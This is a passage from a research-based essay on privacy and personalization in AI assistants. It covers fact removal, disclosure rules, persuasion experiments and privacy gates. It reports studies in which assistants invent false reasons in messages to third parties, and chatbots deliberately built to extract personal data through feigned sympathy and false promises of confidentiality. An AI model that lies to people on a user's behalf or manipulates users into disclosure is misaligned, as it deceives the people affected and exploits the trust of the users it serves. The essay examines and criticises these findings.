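D(x) shouldn't simply count facts, because the harm of disclosing a fact depends on how sensitive it is and who receives it. Nissenbaum objects to the idea of trading privacy for utility because she doesn't regard an appropriate flow of information as a loss of privacy. Her objection is fair if D is meant to measure privacy, but D is still useful as a measure of disclosure because it can show that a question is unnecessary even when a pharmacist might ask it. D can't show that a flow is acceptable, since even a single fact can go to the wrong recipient.

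### Taking facts out of prompts

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) measured how answers change when a user says less. Its dataset contains 9,757 prompts, of which 5,928 came from real users and the rest were real queries with invented personal details added. The main analysis used 384 prompts, each with exactly five sensitive statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed one statement at a time and answered both the original and the shortened prompt. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, then scored both answers.

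| The user wanted | Facts removed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A task carried out | Social and family relationships | −14.25 |
| Personal conversation | Health | −5.78 |
| Personal conversation | Social and family relationships | −2.07 |
| Analysis or reasoning | Health | +0.12 |
| A task carried out | Health | +0.19 |
| Information | Finances | +0.56 |

The last three rows show a flat curve, since removing those facts didn't lower the scores and even raised them a little. The first row shows that the same kind of editing can ruin an answer, presumably because a model can't write to somebody's landlord if the request no longer mentions one. A filter that always removes the same categories of data will therefore sometimes do no harm and sometimes remove information that the request depends on.

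The scores have no natural unit, and they measure predicted approval, not accuracy. When health facts are removed from a personal conversation, the answer may score lower just because it is less sympathetic. The averages also hide differences within each category. Health facts made little difference to tasks overall, but the right answer to some of those tasks may have depended on whether the user takes a blood thinner.

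Liu and colleagues also tried replacing facts with invented ones. In tasks, invented health facts scored 14.04 points worse than leaving the facts out, because the model built its answer on a false illness. In personal conversation, they scored 1.64 points better than leaving the facts out. Invented financial figures also did slightly better than none in problem solving, where the model can show a calculation that users could repeat with their own numbers.

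The researchers removed facts in pairs and compared the drop in score with the sum of the drops from removing each fact alone. They interpret a joint drop smaller than that sum as a sign that the facts overlap, but the arithmetic suggests the opposite. If two facts give the same information, removing either one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it a lot. The joint drop is smaller than the sum when the facts are useful only together, like the diuretic and the blood-pressure drug that are dangerous in combination with ibuprofen. If a user leaves out one of those two medicines, mentioning the other doesn't improve the advice, so removing both facts does no more harm than removing one.

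Users can hardly work all this out before asking each question. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to edit prompts on the user's side, but the more protective of its two modes still let through 40.5% of the sensitive statements.

### Leaving out, being vague and making things up

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, studied the same problem in messages that an assistant writes to other people. They define information sufficiency as achieving a message's purpose while revealing as little private information as possible. Suppose a user needs time off for a job interview and asks an assistant to write to their supervisor. The assistant can leave out the reason, give a vague one, or invent a plausible alternative such as a training course.

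Seven models wrote replies in 792 situations, with each of these strategies and with no protection. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions, and a separate model then read the whole conversation and tried to guess the private facts. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is how well the facts stayed hidden multiplied by how well the message served its purpose.

| Strategy | Average overall score | Rise in exact guesses after the follow-up questions |
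|---|---|---|
| Inventing an alternative | 0.764 | 3.9 points |
| Leaving the fact out | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| No protection | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Being vague | 0.664 | 11.8 points |

Vague replies did worst because they hinted at the truth and sounded evasive, and the models tended to move closer to the real answer when the recipient asked for more. A single-message test would have missed most of this. But the choice of strategy explained only 1.0% of the variation in scores, while differences between situations explained 98.4%. In many cases the request reveals the fact however the assistant words it, as when someone asks for a flexible schedule during chemotherapy or asks which painkiller is safe with warfarin.

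The winning strategy is lying, and the overall score doesn't penalize it. Xiao and colleagues argue that this isn't harmful deception, because the supervisor needs to arrange cover but doesn't need to know the reason. They compare it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of therapy, but that statement is vague, not false. They also restrict the strategy to facts about the user, yet their own sample conversation breaks this rule. When a partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case, the assistant denies that the colleague was involved and blames an invented employee.

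Xiao and colleagues exclude medical settings where treatment depends on the true value, and Liu's experimental result for false health facts supports that choice. A user who takes a blood thinner but tells an assistant they take vitamins may get harmful advice. Being vague probably works much better with an adviser than with a supervisor, because the adviser needs part of the truth. "I take something that thins my blood" is enough to rule out ibuprofen without revealing the drug, the dose or the diagnosis. An assistant can make this easier by asking a yes-or-no question instead of asking for a full list of medicines.

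### Chatbots built to draw people out

People can apply the norms of a setting only if they know which setting they are in, and a chatbot can mislead them about that. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which 502 people used chatbots and learned the study's aim only afterwards. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots, built on Mistral and Llama models, to collect personal data by asking directly, stressing the benefit to the user, or using reciprocity.

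The reciprocal chatbots obtained the most personal information. They offered sympathy and emotional support, told relatable stories about other people, avoided judging the user and promised confidentiality. Users were barely aware of the privacy risks. Across the experiment, the malicious chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, though the typical increase was presumably smaller.

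The reciprocal chatbots misrepresented two of the five parameters. They presented the recipient as a confidant when it was a data collector, and they falsely promised confidentiality, which is a transmission principle. The conversation would have felt appropriate to users who considered whether it was. Ordinary assistants are not secretly designed to collect personal data, but many are designed to be warm and supportive, and even in Google DeepMind's relationship-advice trial, people disclosed more as the days went by.

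### A real need and the wrong recipient

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) reports 756 simulated conversations in which one character, played by a language model, tries to get private information from another, also played by a language model. The researchers varied whether the situation required the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. For each of the four combinations, the table shows how often characters shared the information when Gemini 2.5 Flash played them with no added personality, with memories of trusting others, and with memories of checking requests. The table's examples use a home address, but the conversations also concerned bank accounts and identity numbers.

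| Who asks for the address | Should the character share it? | No added personality | Trusting | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, in a chat about laptops | No | 0 of 27 | 14 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| A shopper who works for a courier, in the same chat | No | 2 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| The shop's marketing team, after a purchase that needs delivery | No | 16 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
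| The shop's delivery team, after the same purchase | Yes | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

Characters without an added personality were good at noticing when nobody needed the information, but much worse at noticing when somebody needed it but the person asking didn't. When three other language models played the characters, they still shared it with the person asking in 12 to 18 of the 27 conversations of this second kind.

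Making the characters sceptical reduced inappropriate sharing only slightly, from 18 of 81 conversations with no added personality to 15. Sceptical characters also refused 5 of the 27 legitimate requests. A person with back pain who refuses to answer a legitimate question could get the wrong drug.

How a character reasoned also affected what they shared. Some asked themselves what a person like them would do, while others compared the consequences of their options. When the asker had a relevant job but no reason to need the information, characters who asked what a person like them would do shared it in 2 of 27 conversations, and those who compared consequences shared it in 15. In one conversation, a farmer planning an irrigation system gave a consultant his tax number because refusing might have delayed a grant application that wasn't part of their project.

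These results come from models imitating people, and real people may be more or less careful. Each set of 27 runs covers only nine scenarios, run three times each, and the four combinations used different stories, so the exact gaps between the rows mean little. The behaviour of the sceptical and trusting characters also partly reflects the memories written for them.

Still, the pattern resembles known scams in which callers pose as loan companies when borrowers expect to hear from one. A shop's assistant could benefit from the same pattern without lying. If it asks about blood thinners before selling a painkiller, the safety reason is genuine, and a customer who checks only whether the question has a good reason will answer without wondering whether the marketing team will also see the answer.

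## Tests that separate better advice from more convincing advice

Google's SymptomAI trial measured accuracy, and the UK AI Security Institute's trial measured whether people followed the advice, but neither measured both. An experiment that did could show whether personal context improves advice or only makes it more convincing. The design below combines elements of existing experiments, but no one has completed a study that uses it.

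### One experiment

Mobile phone plans are a safer topic for this test than painkillers, because a test on painkillers would have to give some participants dangerous advice. Participants say how much data they use, where they travel and what they want from a plan, and a program works out which plans meet those needs at close to the lowest price. The researchers fix this list of right answers before the assistant gives any advice. The program has to use each participant's details because a judge who doesn't know the user can overrate a generic answer, as Kempermann and colleagues found.

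Everyone answers the same questions, so being asked can't explain differences between the groups. The researchers then randomly vary what the assistant receives:

- no personal context
- relevant context, such as how much data the participant uses
- true but irrelevant context, such as the participant's favourite films
- another participant's data use, presented as the user's own

If favourite films raise uptake as much as data use does, people are responding to the advice seeming personal. The last condition shows how much harm a wrong profile does. False personalization did harm in some of the political and charity experiments. *HEART-Bench* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether language models can make the choice a given character would. All 16 models did best with the character's own relevant memories, and they did better with the character's unrelated memories than with someone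 else's relevant ones.

The researchers also vary whether the context can affect the plan, the message or both. One model picks the plan and another writes the message, and the context goes to the first model, the second or both. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) similarly separates content from presentation. Participants see either an aggressive or a conservative pension portfolio, with or without a written rationale.

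Three kinds of context and three ways of using them make nine groups, and the group without context makes ten. Two more groups would help explain the results. In one, the message falsely says it draws on the user's answers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) includes a similar cue, which describes an AI as using a participant's earlier rounds while its recommended number stays the same. In the other extra group, the assistant asks its questions again during the conversation and ignores the replies.

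The researchers first record how often the assistant's own recommendations are right. A good model may make too few mistakes for them to study how people respond to wrong advice, so they then show each participant one recommendation they know is right and one they know is wrong. For the same reason, Google DeepMind's paperclip task mixed plausible and impossible suggestions.

Participants choose a plan before they see each recommendation and can change it afterwards. Otherwise, someone who already wanted the recommended plan would count as having followed the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected a first choice this way. People may stick with their first choice, though, so the experiment would probably understate how readily they follow advice when they have no opinion yet.

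### Changing only the wording

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) ran something close to the wording-only part. They had 240 American investors rank three drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their job, income, age and values, while using the same evidence about the companies.

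When the chatbot used these personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. People who saw the personal arguments also ended up closer to the chatbot's ranking and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Matching the chatbot's style to people's personalities had no significant effect once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

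Personal facts couldn't have made the recommendation fit better, because the chatbot would have used the same person's age and income to defend the opposite order. The effect looks much larger than the 0.43 points in the political experiments, perhaps because the companies were about equally attractive and a small change in opinion could reverse their order. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company also shifted towards the chatbot's ranking, by about 27 points on a scale from −200 to 200, with or without personal arguments.

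### Telling right advice from wrong

Since none of the rankings was correct, that experiment couldn't show whether personal arguments made people worse judges of advice. The phone-plan experiment could, by measuring discrimination:

*discrimination = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice*

In an invented example, people follow right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time. Personalization raises these rates to 75% and 45%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points, so personalization has made people more likely to follow advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

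Signal detection theory provides a check on this. It assumes that people accept advice when it seems convincing enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart right and wrong advice seem to them, and the criterion, c, is how convincing advice has to be before they accept it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))*

H is the rate at which people follow right advice, F is the rate at which they follow wrong advice, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. In the example, sensitivity rises only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the criterion falls from 0.14 to −0.27. The check matters more when rates are near 0% or 100%. If people followed 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, discrimination would be only 15 points, but sensitivity would still be 0.80.

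A real experiment produced figures much like the invented ones. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. Asking questions raised the share of answers people accepted without changes from 61% to 76% for correct answers and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones.

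Discrimination was therefore 22 points without questions and 24 with them. With 90 people in each group, the experiment couldn't reliably detect even a 10-point change. Detecting a change of that size would take roughly 700 people per group if each saw one right and one wrong recommendation, or about 8,400 people for all twelve groups of the phone-plan experiment.

Most of the extra mistakes involved something the assistant had asked about. For example, it asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommended a self-install lock that would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error concerned something they had answered a question about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They also spent less time reading, about 55 seconds instead of 81. They may have assumed the assistant had dealt with whatever it asked about.

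Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether being asked questions or getting a personalized answer caused this effect, because the assistant always used the replies. Some of the greater acceptance was reasonable, since the answers fit people's preferences better. The group whose assistant asks questions but ignores the replies would help separate the effect of being asked from the effect of personalization.

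Explanations can also persuade people without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no AI experience who saw written explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it corrected their mistake and 73.3% of the time when it replaced their right answer with a wrong one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct final decision by 16%, but their effect on whether people followed the AI didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice. People can make more correct decisions just by following a mostly correct AI more often.

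### How often the advice is right

The total benefit depends on how accurate the advice is and how often people follow it. The table shows results for 100 people who get advice. Without personal context, 80% of the advice is right, and people follow advice at the 60% and 30% rates from the invented example. Better advice is right 90% of the time, and more convincing advice raises the two rates to 75% and 45%. Net benefit is the number of people who follow right advice minus the harm to those who follow wrong advice.

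| Advice | People who follow right advice | People who follow wrong advice | Net benefit if one mistake cancels one success | Net benefit if one mistake cancels five successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal context | 48 | 6 | 42 | 18 |
| Better | 54 | 3 | 51 | 39 |
| More convincing | 60 | 9 | 51 | 15 |
| Better and more convincing | 67.5 | 4.5 | 63 | 45 |

If mistakes and successes matter equally, better advice and more convincing advice have the same benefit, so a company that measured only the total benefit couldn't tell them apart. If mistakes matter five times as much as successes, better advice more than doubles the benefit, while more convincing advice reduces it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between what people lose by following an AI too much or too little and what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

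If personalization raises the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, it helps only when the advice is right often enough. The threshold is 50% if mistakes and successes matter equally, and 83% if mistakes matter five times as much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

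Even 77% is too high, because persuasion matters only when the person would otherwise have chosen differently. When people initially disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62% of the time. Yet they adopted its advice in just 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and in 20% of those where it was wrong. If all mistakes were equally serious, a more convincing AI would have helped these people on average.

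### Testing one question at a time

A developer can test a single personal question without recruiting participants. The developer gives the assistant the same request several times, changing only the user's answer to the question. In some runs, the user declines to answer. A model's replies vary even when the input is the same, so the developer also repeats runs with the same answer to measure how much of the change is due to chance.

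| What changes with the user's answer | Example for back pain | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | Whether the user takes a blood thinner | Check that each recommendation is right |
| Only the wording | Whether the user likes reassurance | Test whether the new wording improves discrimination or only raises uptake |
| Neither | The user's home town | Drop the question, unless the answer should have mattered |

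*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) applies a similar rule to ambiguous factual questions. It instructs a model to ask for clarification only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that the model can reliably give.

The test shows how an assistant's recommendation depends on the user's answer, but not whether the recommendation is right. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen whether or not the user takes a blood thinner, the question is still worth asking, but the assistant is wrong to ignore the answer. A changed recommendation can also be wrong, as when models steered young people towards online surveys because of their age. Some facts matter only in combination, like the diuretic and the blood-pressure drug, so the developer has to repeat the test with users whose other circumstances differ.

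The same fact about a user may be a good reason to change the wording of one answer and the recommendation in another. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist, with whom an assistant can reasonably use more technical language, but for whom it shouldn't choose the treatment they prefer when the patient's test results favour another. In one test, adding accurate and relevant memories lowered a model's accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The questions came from collections designed to expose such failures, so accuracy should fall less on ordinary requests. The test may also have been small, since the percentages would fit a set of as few as 75 questions.

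Developers can automate much of this. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's replies with and without one memory on three requests. The memory should help with the first request, make no difference to the second, and be easy to misuse on the third. For example, an assistant might refuse to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday because it wrongly recorded a colleague's vegetarian diet as the user's. One model judges which reply is better without being told which used the memory, and another judges whether the memory caused the difference.

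The system matched people's decisions about which memories to keep 75.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 72.2% it would have matched by keeping everything. The gap was larger on a measure that gives equal weight to memories people wanted to keep and those they didn't, where the system scored 64% and keeping everything would score 50%.

### What synthetic users had hidden

Tests like these often use synthetic users, with conversations written by a language model. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) is instead based on 550 conversations from 50 real users. Human annotators judged three stages of personalization: extracting facts about a user, choosing which are relevant to a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

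At the first stage, annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts that a model extracted from real conversations, compared with synthetic ones. The most common mistake was inferring a lasting trait from a single piece of evidence, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. The model also mistook details of a task for facts about the user. In one case, it took five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user. Tests with synthetic users tend to miss such problems if those users state their preferences clearly and seldom make requests for other people.

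At the second stage, annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to a new request, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than with people, so a panel of model judges can be unanimous and still be wrong. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

In the third stage, the researchers gave models only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as equal to or worse than generic ones. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 is neutral, so personalization seems to have helped slightly. The model judges gave higher ratings, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of them rated answers higher when they openly mentioned a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the human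 annotators' ratings.

Only the first stage directly compared real and synthetic conversations. The other two compared human judges with model judges. All the human judgments came from three outsiders, who often disagreed with one another and may have missed what the users would have valued. They also rated which answer they preferred, not which was correct. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on model judges, but weak evidence about whether personalization makes advice more accurate.

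### What the tests can miss

In the phone-plan experiment, a program can check the recommendations, but a person or model has to judge whether two messages differ in substance or only in wording. A model can do this for thousands of messages if people check a sample of its judgments, including some on which several models agree.

User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant but also accepted more faulty answers. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personal arguments changed people's decisions but not their opinion of the chatbot. A company that looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement in the first experiment and no change in the second. If it then trained its assistant to raise satisfaction, the assistant could end up making people check its answers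 less.

Many requests for advice have no agreed right answer. Researchers can still measure persuasion by assigning recommendations without regard to what participants already think, as Rahman's team did, but they can't measure discrimination unless some advice is clearly wrong. One solution is to have people write down firm requirements beforehand and count advice as wrong only if it breaks them. For example, recommending a flat that costs more than someone's stated limit is wrong, even if researchers can't tell which of two other flats would be right for them. This method misses subtler mistakes, such as encouraging someone to leave a relationship they could have repaired.

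A single session also can't show what happens as people get used to an assistant, and Raees and Papangelis point out that few studies track reliance over time. People may check advice more carefully after catching several mistakes, or stop checking after a month of good advice. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a familiar conversational style could become more persuasive with repeated use, even though it had no clear effect in their study's ten-minute conversations. Researchers could test this by having people use an assistant for several weeks and adding wrong recommendations near the end, provided the mistakes could do little harm and the researchers corrected them before anyone signed a contract.

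## Rules for what an assistant may ask, keep and use

Companies need separate limits on what an assistant asks, how the answers affect its advice and what happens to the answers later. One assistant might ask a relevant question about blood thinners and then use the answer in a sales message. Another might keep users' private information confidential but ask for far more of it than it needs. A rule against using answers in sales messages wouldn't stop the second assistant from asking for too much.

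### Before asking

The simplest limit is to ask a personal question only if some possible answer would change the advice. This rules out asking for a home town before recommending a painkiller. Developers can test a question by varying the user's answer and seeing whether the advice changes. This test can't show whether a company that asks for a real safety reason then passes the answer to its marketing team.

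The limit has to allow questions whose answers rarely change the advice. Back pain occasionally comes from pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which can permanently damage bladder control unless surgeons operate quickly. Numbness around the genitals is a warning sign, but asking about it is intrusive, and nearly everyone will answer no. If one user in 1,000 has the condition, and missing it loses 10,000 points on the scale used for the painkillers, the question is worth about 10 points. That is more than nine times as much as asking about blood thinners when 1% of users take one. An assistant trained to collect as little as possible might drop this question first, because the answer is sensitive and almost never changes the advice.

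Urgency can also be a reason to stop asking. If the user has already mentioned the numbness, the assistant should send them to an emergency department straight away. Whoever examines them there can ask about their age and medicines.

Developers' published rules largely leave the model to judge when to ask users for clarification. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). The current edition, from October 2026, tells models to cover every reading of an ambiguous request if possible and to seek clarification as needed, according to the summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude similarly favours asking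 when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The question "What should I take for back pain?" is clear, but the assistant lacks a medical fact it needs to answer well, such as whether the user takes blood thinners. A model that asked questions only to clear up ambiguity would never ask about this.

A second limit is that the assistant should say why it is asking. If it says "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take a blood thinner such as Eliquis. Do you take one?", users know what depends on their answer, and the example may help them recognize their own pills. This makes the question longer, and it fails if the reason is too vague to check, such as "so I can give you the best advice". King's College London's malicious chatbots also stressed the benefit to the user as one of their tactics for extracting personal data, so a good explanation also covers where the answer will go.

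Users also need to be able to refuse. If the assistant keeps asking, or withholds all advice until it gets an answer, the disclosure is hardly voluntary. When the assistant accepts a refusal, the user loses whatever the answer would have added to the advice. Treating a refusal as a "no" to the question is dangerous, because people with a condition they would rather not discuss may refuse more often than others. If more than about 3.6% of those who refuse take a blood thinner, paracetamol is the better recommendation for everyone who refuses.

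An assistant can also ask for less precise information. The risk of bleeding from ibuprofen rises with age, but the assistant may only need to ask, "Are you 65 or over?" If the advice changes only at 65, the answer is as useful as an exact age. A band of 60 to 69 would be less useful because it doesn't show whether the user has reached 65. Less precise answers also protect people less than they seem to if the company can look up a date of birth in a connected account, or if several answers together match only one person.

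### While advising

An assistant can use the facts to choose a recommendation before it adapts the wording to the user's personality. As in the phone-plan experiment, one model can make the choice and another can write the message, and only the second is given the user's preferences about tone. The assistant then can't use someone's fear of side effects to promote a pill it was already going to recommend.

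The extra step takes time. It also sometimes makes advice worse, because personality can be a good reason to change the recommendation, as it is for the investor who panics when prices fall. A reasonable exception is to let the first model see traits that users have asked it to consider, but not traits that the assistant has inferred. The separation can still fail at the second step, because a model that writes only the message can leave the recommended drug unchanged but bury the warning about bleeding in the last line.

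The new Model Spec has a similar rule for opinions. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't choose one by guessing what a user prefers. GPT-5.4 did roughly what this rule forbids when it made its assessment of Hegel fit a profile. OpenAI writes that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that how well they follow it will become clear only in use.

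An assistant should also show which facts changed its recommendation. If it says "I suggested paracetamol because my notes say you take Eliquis", the user can correct it if the Eliquis is their father's. These disclosures make answers longer and can embarrass someone who is sharing a screen. They can also be wrong, because a model may name a fact that had no effect on its choice. Running the request again without that fact is a better check than asking the model to explain itself.

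Developers don't entirely agree with this limit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Spec added a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. By Mowshowitz's account, it tells the model to adapt to context without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information, and to use the context silently or naturally where possible. An assistant can silently apply a preference for short answers, but it shouldn't do the same with a medicine that changes which drug is safe, because the user can't correct a record they don't know the assistant used.

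### Wording that helps

Limits on personalized wording shouldn't require the same wording for everyone, because wording that gets more people to follow a correct recommendation helps them. Someone who struggles to read medical language may misunderstand a correct warning. A shift worker may take a medicine properly only if the instructions refer to waking up and going to bed instead of morning and night.

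One way to tell whether wording informs or merely persuades is to ask what it would do if the advice were wrong. If an assistant wrongly recommended ibuprofen to a person on Eliquis, a clearer explanation of how ibuprofen affects bleeding would help them notice the mistake, while a warmer tone would make them less likely to look for one. Reassurance is still useful once somebody has checked the recommendation, because a person too frightened to take a suitable drug stays in pain. But it must not hide the risks, and an assistant's own check of its recommendation can be wrong.

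Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both forbid manipulation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and says Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. By that standard, an assistant may mention a user's fear of side effects when comparing drugs with different side effects. OpenAI's Spec prohibits using the company's models to carry out targeted manipulation or undermine people's autonomy, and Mowshowitz found these "red-line principles" unchanged in the new edition.

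OpenAI also commits to never letting personalization override any principle above the Spec's weakest level, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it, subject to its usage policies. A shop that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model therefore has to respect the ban on manipulation but isn't bound by the commitment on personalization.

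Flattery is easier for a developer to reduce directly. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to cut overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update covered the free plan and the cheap Go plan but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive plans.

### After the advice

It is safest to delete most of a user's answers when the conversation ends. The assistant then can't mistake last spring's short course of Eliquis for a current prescription, and there is nothing left to reuse. But users have to repeat themselves, and some won't. If someone who still takes Eliquis asks about a headache three months later and doesn't mention the drug, the assistant may recommend ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with Eliquis.

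When a fact affects safety, a better rule is for the assistant to offer to save it with its date and source, and to check that it is still true ("Are you still taking Eliquis?") before relying on it. Deletion can also fail if the assistant erases the original message but keeps a summary of it, or a guess based on it, such as "probably has a heart condition".

Mistakes that an assistant has saved need separate treatment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. That should help when a user wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe to take with Eliquis. It may help less when the assistant reads the same claim in its own notes, without the objection it made earlier.

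The case for a limit is clearest when personal context is reused for advertising, and companies have set that limit in different places. When OpenAI announced adverts for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that they wouldn't influence answers, that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations, and that no adverts would appear near sensitive subjects such as health. In its first tests the following month, it could choose adverts using past chats as well as the current topic. It can do this without showing conversations to advertisers because it matches adverts to users itself. As worded, the ban on adverts near health conversations also leaves open whether those conversations can affect adverts elsewhere.

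Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalize adverts in most countries in December 2025, but said it would leave out subjects such as health, religion and politics. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no adverts. Having no adverts removes one reason to reuse personal context, but it also gives up income that could pay for free use. A company that sells subscriptions still has a reason to reuse personal context, because it gains from learning what keeps people subscribed.

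### Rules enforced outside the model

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces these limits outside the language model, instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. The system is a gate, a program with fixed rules that controls which documents the model receives from a store such as a clinic's records. Before releasing a document, the gate checks the role of the person asking, the setting they are acting in, and a label that lists which roles may read the document. For a patient's records, the person must also be assigned to that patient. If any check fails, the model never receives the document. The gate doesn't read the wording of the request, so clever phrasing can't get around it.

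The researchers had 24 invented people each request 105 synthetic documents. The gate allowed 259 of the 2,520 requests and refused the rest, exactly as the written policy required. This mainly shows that the gate's code had no bugs, since it was applying labels a person had written.

In the more informative test, language models wrote the labels. Across seven set-ups, they matched the human's rating of how sensitive a document was 78% to 86% of the time, but matched the list of who could read it only 23% to 80% of the time. With their labels, the gate wrongly allowed between 9 and 64 requests and wrongly refused between 26 and 100. Only one person wrote the original labels, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But when each set-up labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed.

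Thornton and colleagues also tested the models, without the gate, on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The most accurate model matched the label based on the court's ruling 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the prohibited disclosures.

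The same design could protect an assistant's memories. A note about Eliquis could carry a label that allows its use only for health advice, and the gate would withhold it from the part of the system that writes sales messages. Privacy Conductor already refuses a doctor who requests a patient's record while acting as an administrator. A shop's assistant is harder to govern because it may advise and sell in the same conversation, so the system has to determine which it is doing. If a language model makes that decision, the design is again exposed to the model's mistakes. The gate also enforces whatever policy it is given, so a shop that writes its own policy could let sales messages use the note.

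The gate also controls only which stored documents reach the model. A user's answer to the assistant's question goes straight into the conversation. Privacy Conductor has no rule for whether the assistant should ask the question or what it says after the user answers.

### Training for appropriate disclosure

Developers can also train the model itself to disclose less. Reinforcement learning gives a model a score for each output and adjusts it to score higher. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, uses it with about 700 synthetic examples in which some personal facts suit the task and others don't. The score is simple:

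*score = share of the suitable facts included − share of the unsuitable facts included*

A reply scores 0.5 if it includes all the suitable facts and half the unsuitable ones, or half the suitable facts and none of the unsuitable ones. The model therefore gets the same score for an indiscreet reply as for an incomplete one, and a single score doesn't show which mistake it made.

*It Takes Two* (2026) describes SELFCI, a method that separates the two mistakes. The model first writes explanations of why each fact does or doesn't belong in the reply. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One sees the explanations for including facts, the other sees the explanations for leaving facts out, and the model learns to choose words that both teachers find likely:

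*target probability ∝ (first teacher's probability)^λ × (second teacher's probability)^(1−λ)*

The first teacher's weight is λ, which the researchers set to 0.5. Suppose both teachers give one word a probability of 0.4, while a second word gets 0.8 from the first teacher and 0.01 from the second. An ordinary average would put the second word slightly ahead. The formula gives the two words weights of 0.4 and about 0.09, so a very low probability from one teacher is nearly enough to rule a word out.

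The table shows results for two small models. The last column comes from PrivacyLens, a separate test in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks involving sensitive information.

| Model and training | Left out unsuitable facts | Included suitable facts | Did both | Leaked sensitive facts in PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 65% | 53% | 35% | 26% |
| With reinforcement learning | 83% | 78% | 64% | 21% |
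| With SELFCI | 82% | 81% | 66% | 21% |
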